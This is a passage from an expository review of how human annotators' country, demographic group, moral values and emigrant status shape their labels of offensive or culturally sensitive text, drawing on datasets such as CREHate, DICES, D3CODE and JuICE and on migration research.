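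### Judging one's own country

All of these annotators judged texts, whereas Borah and colleagues asked people about customs. Their study is relevant to whether people who disagree in their personal views still agree about the norm, a question the value surveys left open.

Their 200 participants came from Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and each read seven of 63 scenarios, set in their own country, a nearby one or a distant one. For each scenario they answered both questions, about what they would do and about what most people there would consider appropriate, by choosing between a local custom and a personal preference. (The paper counts 4,098 valid judgments, more than the 2,800 this design would produce, perhaps because it includes some of the additional ratings that participants gave.)

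Asking participants what they would do can produce the opposite answer from asking them what is appropriate. In one scenario, a Brazilian host offers coffee late in the day to a guest who would rather avoid caffeine. One in five Brazilian participants said they would accept the coffee, but four in five said that accepting was appropriate.

Borah and colleagues measured agreement as the share of participants who picked the more common answer, so an even split counts as 50%. It was lowest when people judged their own country:

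| Setting of the scenario | Would follow the custom | Said the custom was appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| Nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| Distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

In these scenarios, annotators from the same country agreed no more about what is appropriate than about what they would do themselves. If culture is, as Schwartz argued, a set of expectations that people recognise whether or not they share them, they should have agreed more about what is appropriate. Support for the custom was more consistent in scenarios about food, hospitality and greetings than in those about gift-giving and privacy.

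Borah and colleagues attribute the low own-country figure to familiarity. People who live with a custom know its exceptions, so it seems negotiable to them, while they see foreign cultures in simpler terms. The paper cites earlier psychological research showing that people perceive more variety within their own group than in others.

Foreigners could also agree more often because they share a stereotype. If participants from Britain and Brazil have absorbed the same simplified picture of Afghanistan, they will agree about Afghan customs regardless of how much Afghans agree. On this reading, the residents' 80% reflects informed judgment, and shared ignorance inflates the foreigners' figures to near 90%. This fits the familiarity account well, since a stereotype is a simple picture, but it means that the foreigners' high agreement is the surprising result, rather than the residents' lower agreement.

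Participants may also have deferred to foreign customs out of politeness, which would explain why 79% would follow the custom in a distant country but only 66% would at home. Politeness doesn't explain the answers about appropriateness. For distant countries, support for the custom was only five points higher than at home, while agreement was about eight points higher.

Two more mundane explanations are harder to dismiss. First, the home and foreign scenarios differed. The home scenarios took place in the five participant countries, while the foreign ones also covered places such as Nepal and Afghanistan, and the home scenarios may have been closer calls. Second, small groups inflate this measure of agreement. If opinion in the population splits 70 to 30, a group of ten will show 71% agreement on average and a group of three will show 79%. Many of the percentages reported for single scenarios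 are multiples of a fifth or a sixth, which suggests groups of about five or six. If fewer people judged each foreign scenario than each home scenario, that alone could produce much of the gap. Asking equal numbers of Nepalis and foreigners to judge the same Nepali scenarios would settle both points.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators from one country may disagree because some were careless, the item is ambiguous, they lack context, or they hold different views. Only different views clearly show that the culture is divided. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) does not call plausible differences in labelling "disagreement", because that word implies that the answers can't all be right.

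CREHate has examples of three of these causes. One post asks whether gay people have cards and whether the cards are sparkly, which could be mockery or a friendly joke. Another mentions the repeal of "377A", and readers outside Singapore may not know that this was the law against sex between men. A third accuses an IRA supporter of supporting terrorism, and readers who understand it may still disagree about whether it is hateful. Two of the paper's authors assigned causes to 400 posts on which countries differed, and attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Before discussing their answers, they agreed only moderately on the causes (a kappa of 0.56).

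Disagreement also depends on the task. Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus* that the same text can be clear under one set of instructions and ambiguous under another.

#### Asking the same person twice

Asking annotators to label the same items twice shows how much of their disagreement is stable. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked 16 Americans to label 50 items from each of four tasks, then label the same items again two weeks later. When spotting offensive language, annotators matched their own earlier answers 74.4% of the time and another annotator's answers 68.3% of the time.

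In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, annotators disagreed with each other on 31.7% of judgments, and with themselves on 25.6% when they judged the same item again. If each person has a fixed probability of calling an item offensive, people can't, on average, disagree with each other less than they disagree with themselves. Lasting differences between annotators then account for only the remaining six points, or about a fifth of the disagreement between them. The share is probably higher for ordinary posts, because the study used items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

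Every annotator repeated between 67.5% and 81.5% of their own answers, so a few careless workers don't explain the inconsistency. The items were probably difficult for everyone. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that an item is subjective if people are consistent with themselves but not with each other, and that it is ambiguous or poorly labelled if they are consistent with neither. In a test of this rule, two experts sorted the items into "subjective", "ambiguous" and "straightforward", but they agreed poorly with each other, and their categories didn't predict how consistent the annotators had been.

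Other work finds more stability. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let annotators choose several labels if they were unsure, and 83% of responses contained just one. It concluded that much of the variation is between people who are each fairly certain. But someone can be certain today and just as certain of the opposite answer in two weeks, and only asking them again would reveal the change. In the case study of *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), annotators' lasting tendencies and consistent patterns in who agreed with whom mattered more than ambiguous items did.

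*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal", and found disagreement on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, annotators split only between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 42.6% of the contested posts. The paper takes this as a sign that people draw the line in different places. That may well be true, but individual annotators who are unsure where the line falls would also waver most between neighbouring categories. Asking the same annotators to label the same posts again could distinguish these explanations, but Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers reporting such repeat judgments among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

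#### Asking for reasons

Annotators' written explanations can reveal mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, and explained each label. They then judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with names removed. If someone rejects their own explanation, the label was probably an error. If others accept an explanation for a label they didn't choose, the disagreement is more likely to be legitimate.

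Explanations for a label are less reliable when they come from someone other than the annotator. Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States why annotators from the two countries had labelled certain memes differently. About 85% of the explanations fell under cultural themes, such as sensitivity about minorities or historical context, and about 10% under ambiguity. Comparing panels suggests a smaller role for culture. The two countries' panels differed on 33% of memes, but mixed panels differed on 21%, and two panels from one country would differ on perhaps 17%. Nationality can therefore explain between a third and a half of the American–Indian mismatch. People who know both cultures can find a cultural reason for almost any difference between them, even one that arose because three of the five annotators on a panel happened to be strict.

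Annotators can also choose the same label for different reasons. In one dialogue that Ajayi and colleagues describe, a user asks who else is human but undeserving of the right to life, and the chatbot answers with a sarcastic remark about opponents of abortion. All six volunteers labelled the reply unsafe. One Nigerian found it toxic and violent, another thought the sarcasm could upset people, and an Indian volunteer objected that the chatbot hadn't opposed the user's bias. Removing the sarcasm would address the second objection but not the third.

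## Does an annotator's demographic group predict their judgment?

An annotator's gender, age, race or region poorly predicts how they will judge a particular text, even though demographic groups often differ in their average judgments. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of annotators in three datasets of offensive or unsafe text. Pairs gave the same answer 63 to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, and pairs from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often.

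This is a problem for developers who hope that a few annotators from each demographic group will cover the range of opinion in a country. That approach assumes that even when a country's people disagree too much to share one label, people within a group, such as women or young people, agree with each other.

### Different averages, overlapping people

The ecological fallacy, inferring one person's view from a group average, is a risk with demographic groups as well as with countries. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of African-American English. White annotators may label it toxic more often on average, but that doesn't mean any particular white annotator will.

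The size of the mistake depends on how much the groups overlap. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English-language social media comments on a five-point scale starting at 0 ("not offensive at all"). (The same ratings make up *D3CODE*.) The average was 1.19 in the Arab countries, the highest of eight world regions, and 0.80 in Oceania, one of the two lowest. The standard deviations were 1.48 and 1.19, about three or four times the difference between the two averages.

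If the region is unknown, the best guess for a single rating by a person from one of these two regions is about 1.00, with a typical error (the root mean square) of 1.36 points. Knowing the region changes the best guess to 1.19 or 0.80 and reduces the typical error to 1.34. Much of this error comes from not knowing which comment the person rated. But Wang and colleagues found that even among people rating the same comment, no demographic category explained more than 6.2% of the variation in this dataset. Explaining 6.2% would reduce the typical error by only about 3%.

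Groups can also have the same average rating but differ in how widely their ratings are spread. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, describe a Reddit comment about abortion laws that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. All the men chose the middle of the scale or just below it. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive, yet the two groups had the same average. With four people in each group, the difference in spread may be due to chance, but comparing averages could not detect it in groups of any size.

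### Evidence that groups differ

Average offensiveness ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions that Davani and colleagues compared. The regional differences remained after they controlled for age, gender or self-reported socioeconomic status. Giving half the participants a definition of "extremely offensive" narrowed the differences somewhat but didn't remove them.

A majority vote also overrules some groups more often than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how well each of 1,481 annotators agreed with the majority label on whether tweets were positive or negative. Agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance) averaged 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. This difference was statistically significant, but differences by gender and political affiliation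 were not.

The standard deviations were about 0.26 and 0.27, so here too the groups overlap heavily. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator has about a 45% chance of agreeing with the majority more than a randomly chosen White annotator does. More than 450 of the annotators had very low agreement with the majority label, far more than the racial gap could produce. Majority voting overrules annotators mostly because of individual differences, though it overrules members of some groups slightly more often.

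A much larger difference appears in DICES, a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In one part of the dataset, described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 104 Americans from several racial and age groups rated all 350 conversations. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe.

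Knowing a rater's race helps to predict their answer here. Guessing "unsafe" for all 48 raters would be right for 25 of them (52%), while guessing "unsafe" only for the Black raters would be right for 32 (67%). The second method still misjudges a third of the raters, even though Homan and colleagues picked this conversation because it shows a large racial difference.

### Measuring agreement within and across groups

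Comparing averages doesn't show whether the members of a group agree with each other. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, proposed a measure that does, which they calculate in three steps:

1. Measure agreement within the group, using Krippendorff's alpha. This is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance.
2. Measure agreement across groups in the same way, but with pairs made up of one person from the group and one from outside it.
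3. Divide the agreement within the group by the agreement across groups.

A ratio of 1 means group members agree with each other as much as with outsiders. A ratio above 1 suggests a shared perspective, and a ratio below 1 means members agree more with outsiders.

The 22 Latine (Latino or Latina) raters in DICES had an agreement score (alpha) of 0.215 among themselves and 0.189 with everyone else, a ratio of 1.14. About two-thirds of the answers in the dataset were "safe", so two people answering at random in those proportions would disagree 44% of the time. If that rate holds for both kinds of pair, the ratio reflects only a small difference, with Latine raters agreeing on about 65% of conversations among themselves and about 64% with everyone else.

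| Raters in DICES | Number | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Grouping annotators by both race and gender shows larger differences than grouping them by either alone, including two patterns that race alone would have hidden. White men agreed with each other unusually often, largely because they rated conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe. White women agreed more with annotators outside their group than with each other.

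But these groups are small. To check whether the ratios could be due to chance, *GRASP* shuffles the raters' demographic profiles many times and recalculates the ratio after each shuffle. Of the ratios in the table, only the one for the nine White men remains significant after a correction for testing many groups.

### Predicting one person's answers

If demographic groups had strong shared perspectives, a model given an annotator's group should predict that person's answers better. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) tested this with 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans. Their basic model learned each annotator's habits from that person's own ratings, about 22 per person. They then added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also trained the model with annotators assigned to groups at random.

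Predictions that used annotators' real demographic groups were no better than predictions that used random groups. The F1 scores here run from 0 to 100 and give the rarer label as much weight as the common one. For male annotators, F1 was 68.00 without gender, 67.66 with it and 67.63 with shuffled genders. For female annotators, the scores were 62.23, 62.25 and 62.41. No difference was statistically significant for any of the four demographic attributes.

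This was a demanding test because the model already had each person's record. A group label might still help predict the judgments of someone new. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) examined that case using five datasets, in which 2,614 annotators gave 147,297 ratings of qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on texts accompanied by the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, both or neither.

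For annotators whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved predictions, but an annotator's identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number gave almost no further benefit. For annotators who were not in the training data, demographics barely improved predictions over the text alone.

The contrast suggests that the model had learned to recognise individual annotators. To check, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators who had a unique combination of attributes with those who shared theirs with others. The improvement came mainly from annotators with unique combinations. If a dataset has only one Asian man aged 60 to 69 with a graduate degree, his profile identifies him, and a model can learn his habits without learning anything about older Asian men.

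Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, got a more favourable result. They trained a model to predict how much annotators would disagree about a text, and adding the annotators' gender, ethnicity and education improved its predictions. However, this is a different task from predicting which answer each annotator gives. Some of the annotator profiles also included an exact age and political leaning, so part of the improvement may again have come from recognising individuals.

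Individual differences can also look like group differences in ordinary statistics. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed 13,036 offensiveness ratings from 262 people, about 50 each. If a few of the women happen to be strict, their hundreds of ratings can look like strong evidence about women. When Maurer and colleagues accounted for each annotator's tendency to rate high or low, no demographic trait had a reliable effect on its own, although an earlier analysis of the same data had found some. But hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones.

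### How both findings can be true

Wang and colleagues explain the apparent conflict by dividing each judgment into how people in general see the text, a shift shared by the annotator's demographic group, and the annotator's personal deviation. As with countries, averaging over many people in a group cancels out most of the personal deviations but leaves the group's shift. By the same reliability formula, a category that explains 6.2% of the variation among individuals explains about two-thirds of the variation among averages of 30 people.

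Wang and colleagues also found this pattern in the predictions of language models. Giving nine models the annotators' demographic profiles left their accuracy on individual answers at about 59%. But when the predictions for each text were averaged and compared with the annotators' average, the squared error fell from 0.191 to as low as 0.128. Part of this gain may be unrelated to demographics. A model given only the text receives the same input for every annotator, so its yes-or-no answer should vary little. Adding different profiles produces a mix of answers, whose average is usually closer to that of a divided group. A control with shuffled profiles, like the one in the 2023 study, could separate the two explanations.

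Based on the percentages from the lynching conversation, a random panel of five White raters would label it unsafe about 25% of the time, and a panel of five Black raters about 84% of the time. Guessing individual raters' answers from their race would be wrong a third of the time, but the racial makeup of a small panel largely determines its label.

In DICES as a whole, no single demographic category explained more than 1.7% of the variation among raters of the same conversation. Only about 22% of the 350 conversations concerned race, and experts judged more than 40% of the 350 to be benign, so many conversations gave raters little reason to divide along racial lines. The average effect across all conversations can therefore be close to zero even when raters split sharply on a few.

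The subject of a text doesn't always indicate which demographic category will predict annotators' judgments. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of tweets labelled for sexism, the annotator's gender had no significant effect, but region did. The odds that an annotator from Africa would call a tweet sexist were about one-seventeenth of those in the comparison group.

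The link between a demographic category and agreement can also vary by region. *GRASP* applied its ratio to the *D3CODE* ratings, and women as a whole scored 1.02, meaning almost no shared perspective. North American women scored 1.31, but so did North Americans in general, so gender added nothing. In the Indian region the ratio was 1.04 for everyone and 0.66 for women, who agreed with each other less than they did with outsiders.

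### Moral values instead of demographics

If the usual demographic categories predict annotators' judgments poorly, annotators' values might predict them better. Davani and colleagues had participants complete a 36-item questionnaire on six moral concerns, each scored from 1 to 5. Differences in two of them, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation), accounted for a statistically significant part of the regional differences in offensiveness ratings. However, Care accounted for only 0.034 points and Purity for only 0.007, while the highest and lowest regions differed by 0.39.

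People from the same country also differ in their moral concerns. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 for Purity. Two people from the same country who were two points apart on Care, half the scale, would differ by only 0.28 points on average in their ratings. Davani and colleagues found no significant effect of a country's average Care score. But that estimate was larger (0.27) and based on only 21 countries, so we can't conclude from their data that national values matter less than personal ones.

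*D3CODE* directly compares grouping annotators by moral values with grouping them by region. Davani and colleagues sorted the annotators into six clusters with similar moral concerns and computed the *GRASP* ratio for each. One cluster reached 1.46, higher than any region. Four were close to 1, and the cluster whose members agreed least with the moral statements scored 0.75. Six of the eight regions were significantly above 1. Xu and Jurgens cite this line of research as showing that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography does. The ratios don't clearly support that, since grouping by region more consistently produced groups with a shared perspective.

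Annotators' attitudes to the task seem more useful than their demographic group for predicting their judgments. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people's use of social media, and their opinion on whether toxic content is a problem, greatly helped to predict their hate speech labels. It is less clear that such opinions explain the labels, because someone who thinks online toxicity is a serious problem has already expressed part of the judgment that the researcher wants to predict.

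### Caste, sect, dialect and class

In the study by Davani and colleagues, consistent differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. The 39.5% covers everything that makes one participant rate higher than another within a country, including any social division that the researchers didn't record, so it may reflect more than personal taste.

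The categories that datasets do record are mostly those familiar to American researchers. Together, the four datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed include gender, age, race, education, income, politics, religion and sexuality, but not caste, sect or dialect. *D3CODE* kept to categories that people recognise in most countries, and acknowledges that it therefore did not analyse caste. A comment mocking university places reserved for lower castes might divide Indian annotators as sharply as the lynching conversation divided Americans, but the dataset would show only that Indians disagreed. Unrecorded divisions of this kind may be one reason why women in the Indian region agreed so little with each other, though careless answers would have the same effect.

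Participants reported their own socioeconomic status, so the data partly capture class. But participants also had to belong to an online survey panel and report good English. In Egypt or Vietnam, these requirements exclude much of the population, and those who remain probably have more similar schooling than the population as a whole. A small effect of class among participants is therefore weak evidence that class has a small effect in the country.

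Differences in language can be mistaken for annotator errors. Fleisig and colleagues mention Venezuelan workers whose image labels were counted as errors because the Spanish words covered slightly different sets of objects from their English translations. A similar mismatch could arise between two dialects of one language, and no one could detect it from a dataset that recorded only "Spanish speaker".

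Unrecorded categories such as caste and sect may not predict judgments well. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. Ethnicity explained very little of the disagreement in value surveys. Caste or sect might predict judgments of ordinary texts no better, but still matter a great deal for insults aimed at a particular caste or sect. To find out, researchers would need to record these categories and include such insults, though asking annotators about their caste or sect could put them at risk in some countries.

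### Varied people, similar views

A demographically varied panel may therefore contain little more variety of opinion than a uniform one. In the DICES example, two Latine raters disagree on about 35% of conversations, and a Latine rater and someone from another group disagree on about 36%, so replacing half of an all-Latine panel with people from other groups would barely change how often its members disagree. A panel balanced by age, gender and race might also consist entirely of graduates who think online abuse is a serious problem.

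Fleisig and colleagues still favour recruiting people from a range of backgrounds, partly because they think these people should have a say even when they usually agree with everyone else. There is also a practical reason to do so, because developers seldom know in advance which of several thousand texts will resemble the lynching conversation, and an all-White panel would probably label such a text safe.

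## Do people who have emigrated judge as residents do?

Emigrants' values tend to lie between those of the country they left and those of the country they moved to, so a panel of emigrants will probably judge some things differently from a panel of residents. The size of the difference is hard to estimate, because most of the evidence comes from surveys about religion, gender and family rather than from annotation.

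Developers have practical reasons to hire emigrants. Emigrants often speak English, the language of many annotation guidelines. Many live in countries where crowdsourcing platforms operate and can easily pay people, and some study at the universities where researchers build datasets. Most of the volunteers who labelled chatbot dialogues for Ajayi and colleagues lived abroad.

### Three parts of the gap

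Today's gap between emigrants and residents depends on three things:

- **selection**, meaning how the people who left already differed from those who stayed;
- **change abroad**, meaning how emigrants' views have changed since they left;
- **change at home**, meaning how residents' views have changed over the same period.

gap today = selection + change abroad − change at home

Change at home has a minus sign because residents who move in the same direction as the emigrants close the gap.

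Suppose people rate how justifiable divorce is on a ten-point scale. These numbers are invented:

| | Those who left | Those who stayed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2000, when the emigrants left | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Today | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

Selection is 1.0, change abroad is 1.5 and change at home is 1.5, so the gap today is 1.0 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1.0. This is the same as in 2000, even though both groups have become much more accepting of divorce. If residents had instead reached 7.0, the gap would be −0.5. The emigrants would be stricter than the residents, even though they were more permissive when they left and have become more permissive since.

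The answer also depends on whether annotators report their own view or what they think people in the country believe. In the table, the emigrants' own views are 1.0 above the residents' average, so using them would make the country look too permissive. But if the emigrants still picture the country as it was in 2000, they will say that people there rate divorce at about 4.0, which is 1.5 too low and would make the country look too strict.

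### Who leaves

To measure selection, researchers need to know what people were like before they left, which surveys of migrants rarely record. In the European Social Survey, for example, migrants put more weight on independence and less on tradition than people who never moved, but they gave those answers after migrating, so researchers can't separate selection from change abroad.

Knudsen (2019), in *Those Who Stayed*, avoided the problem by studying Scandinavia between 1850 and 1920, when about a quarter of the population emigrated. No one had surveyed the values of nineteenth-century Norwegians, so she inferred them from first names. Parents seem to choose common names when they care more about their child fitting in and rare names when they care more about the child standing out, and the child has no say in the choice. Among her checks of this measure, she found that countries where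 common baby names are more prevalent today score lower on Hofstede's measure of individualism, and that local newspapers in nineteenth-century Sweden used "I" more often relative to "we" as names in their district became less common.

Knudsen linked 936,125 boys in early censuses to later records and found that about 5.4% had emigrated. She left out girls because women usually changed their surname at marriage, which made them hard to trace. A boy whose name was one standard deviation more common than another's was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points less likely to emigrate.

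That difference is large relative to 5.4%, but the two groups still overlapped heavily. By a rough calculation, emigrants' names were about 0.3 standard deviations rarer than those of people who stayed. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen emigrant would have a rarer name than a randomly chosen person who stayed about 58% of the time.

Selection was weaker in decades when more people left the same district, when more had already left, and when unusual cold damaged farming. Knudsen's explanation is that leaving is socially easier when neighbours are going too. Emigrants with common names were also more likely to travel with relatives or people from their town, and to associate with Scandinavians and maintain Scandinavian customs after they arrived. If this holds today, members of a large, established diaspora may resemble residents more than lone emigrants do. A project that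 recruits through a community association may then get different judgments from one that recruits through a university.

Docquier, Tansel and Turati (2017), in *Do Emigrants Self-Select along Cultural Traits?*, studied a recent case, using Gallup polls from 17 countries in and around the Middle East and North Africa. About 24% of people said they would like to move abroad permanently. Those who wanted to move to a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were less religious than other people of the same region, age and education. If one person was a standard deviation less religious than another, their odds of wanting to move were about 16% higher, and their odds of planning to do so within a year were about 28% higher. (The paper gives the first effect as 13.5 percentage points, but its model can't produce a rise of even 4 points, so the figure is probably a relative increase.)

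These odds imply that would-be emigrants were only about 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations less religious than comparable people who wanted to stay. The difference in an actual panel could be larger, because the estimate controls for age and education, and would-be emigrants were also younger and better educated. Views on gender equality were a much weaker predictor of wanting to emigrate, with a clear effect only in some groups, such as people aged 15 to 30 and single women.

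Selection also varied by destination. Religiosity mattered more for people who wanted to go to North America than for those who preferred Europe, and it had no detectable effect for people who preferred Turkey or a country outside the OECD. An Egyptian annotator in Toronto is therefore more likely than one in Riyadh to be less religious than the average Egyptian. English-language platforms can probably also recruit more easily in Toronto.

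People who want to leave don't always do so, because visas and money also determine who goes. The correlation between aspirations and actual migration flows was only 0.435. The direction of selection can also depend on how researchers measure a trait. Docquier and colleagues cite a study of Roman Catholic students in Mexico in which those who took part in more religious activities were less keen to leave, while those with a stronger inner spirituality were keener to live and work in the United States.

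### What changes after they leave

*Muslim Integration into Western Cultures* (Inglehart and Norris, 2009) pooled value surveys from 1981 to 2007 and scored people on four 100-point scales. The averages for 20 mostly Muslim countries and 22 Western ones differed by about 25 points on each of religiosity, gender equality and sexual liberalization (tolerance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality), but by only about 10 points on support for democracy. Muslims living in Western countries scored roughly halfway between the two averages on all four scales.

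Inglehart and Norris conclude that Muslim migrants gradually absorb much of the culture around them. But they suspect that the migrants' halfway position also partly reflects selection, meaning that people who emigrate already differ from those who stay. In the Gallup data, would-be emigrants were about 4 to 7 points less religious than comparable people who wanted to stay, on a 100-point version of the scale that Docquier and colleagues used. On a different scale, Muslims in the West were about 12 points less religious than people in Muslim countries. If the two scales were equivalent, selection would account for between a third and three-fifths of the difference. The questions and countries were not the same, so this very rough comparison suggests only that neither selection nor change abroad is negligible.

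The comparison is also weak because it measures Muslims in the West against an average across 20 countries as different as Turkey, Pakistan and Mali, not against the countries they or their parents came from. If more of them came from the less religious countries, they would look partly assimilated even if nobody had changed.

Inglehart and Norris expected migrants to keep what they had learned as children, including views on religion and gender roles, and to change their political views more readily. On gender equality, however, Muslims in Western countries were much closer to the Western average than to the average for Muslim countries. Selective emigration doesn't easily explain this, at least for people from the Middle East and North Africa, since views on gender did little to predict who wanted to leave.

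Comparing recent migrants with long-settled ones gives better evidence of change. Inglehart and Norris describe a study by Moreno, which found that Mexicans in the United States had values slightly closer to those of Anglo-Americans than to those of Mexicans in Mexico. Mexicans who had lived there for more than 20 years were slightly closer to Americans than more recent arrivals were. Because the two groups of migrants differed only slightly, most of the difference between migrants and Mexicans in Mexico probably existed before the migrants left or appeared fairly soon afterwards. Even the slight difference between the two groups may overstate change, because migrants who never felt at home may have returned to Mexico and so be missing from the long-settled group.

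### What changes at home

Emigration can change the country that people leave. If a quarter of the population goes, the average among those who remain shifts by a quarter of the gap between leavers and stayers. With a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, as in Scandinavia, the shift is less than 0.08 standard deviations. Selection already includes this immediate shift, but the effect can last because children then grow up with fewer individualists around them.

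Knudsen found signs that the effect lasted. In Scandinavian districts that had lost more of their individualists during the mass emigration, babies had more common names in 2015, and residents gave less individualistic answers in value surveys between 1981 and 2012. This held after she controlled for total emigration. She describes this evidence as more descriptive than her evidence on who left, and other differences between districts could have contributed. For the Middle East and North Africa, Docquier and colleagues estimate that selective emigration hardly affects the values of the population left behind.

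Emigrants may also narrow the gap between themselves and residents by passing on ideas from abroad to relatives and friends, if residents adopt those ideas. Docquier and colleagues mention work by Rapoport and colleagues on such transfers, but leave open whether they outweigh the effect of selection.

Most changes in attitudes in emigrants' home countries probably have little to do with emigration. Inglehart and Norris note that views on homosexuality, divorce and gender equality have changed quickly in rich industrial countries and slowly in preindustrial ones. Someone who left Japan 20 years ago may therefore be more out of date on these subjects than someone who left Mali at the same time.

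An annotator's outdated knowledge matters most when a judgment depends on recent events or language. A Singaporean who left in the 1990s would recognise a reference to 377A, the law against sex between men, but may never have heard the insults people used while arguing about its repeal.

### The children of emigrants

Many people who identify with a country's diaspora were born abroad, and the three-part account does not fit them well. Selection affects them only through their parents, and they have no earlier views formed in the country to compare with their present ones. Much of what they know about it may also be second-hand and out of date. For example, someone born in Bradford to parents who left Pakistan in 1975 may know the Pakistani manners of that time very well.

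Some values persist in families. Inglehart and Norris cite Rice and Feldman, who found strong correlations between the values of American ethnic groups and those of their countries of origin, two or three generations after migration. But a correlation shows only that the groups kept their relative positions. It would be just as strong if every group had moved nine-tenths of the way to the American average.

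Growing up in a country also seems to shape people's values deeply, even among religious minorities. In earlier work by Inglehart and Welzel, Nigerian Muslims had values closer to those of Nigerian Christians than to those of Indian Muslims. By analogy, the children of emigrants should resemble their neighbours more than they resemble people in their parents' country of origin. But their values don't always fall between the two cultures. Ethnographers have described young British Bangladeshis who turned to revivalist Islam in reaction to their alienation from the West, which their parents' generation may not have done.

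### What recruitment rules allow

Recent datasets differ in whom they accept as a judge of a culture. Three datasets from 2026 used looser rules than CREHate did:

- *JuICE* (2026) tests whether AI models can spot cultural and linguistic mistakes in longer texts, such as stories and advice. Its annotators came from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh.
- Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, introduced Voir Dire, a set of 626 AI-generated images of food, clothing and buildings with a question about each, to compare American and mainland-Chinese judgments.
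- Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026), in *NepPlural*, collected YouTube comments about young people leaving Nepal and had annotators label the attitudes in 300 of them.

| Dataset | Annotators | Requirement | Would it admit someone who left 20 years ago? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREHate | 5 per post from each country | Citizen and resident, with most of their life spent there | No |
| *JuICE* | 44 from four countries | At least half their life in the country, and proficiency in English and the local language | Yes, if they grew up there and left at 20 or older |
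| Voir Dire | 5 American, 5 mainland-Chinese | Fluency in both cultures | Yes |
| *NepPlural* | 3 | Native speaker of Nepali | Yes |

*JuICE* describes its annotators as local residents, but its half-a-life rule requires them to have spent at least half their lives in the country, not to live there now. A 22-year-old who left at 11 therefore qualifies, while a 50-year-old who arrived at 26 and never left doesn't. The rule is better suited to catching some mistakes than others. One AI-written story presented the scent of jasmine as peaceful, though many Indonesians associate it with spirits and funerals. People who grew up in Indonesia would probably still notice that after years away. Another story put a character in a Bangladeshi coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Someone who left Dhaka 15 years ago may not notice that, because they may not know where people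 meet now.

*JuICE* kept a mistake in the dataset only if every human who checked it agreed. If one annotator had lived in Dhaka until last year and the other had spent ten years in Toronto, the dataset would lose mistakes that only the first could recognise. The panels are unusual in age and gender as well as residence, since four-fifths of the Korean annotators were under 25 and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men.

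The Voir Dire annotators rated images on a five-point scale. One theme was convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality and mainland Chinese people with fresh, reliable meals. The two groups' average ratings of an image differed by 1.77 points and were slightly negatively correlated (−0.12). Lee, Sharma and colleagues think the differences would probably have been larger if the annotators had known only one of the cultures.

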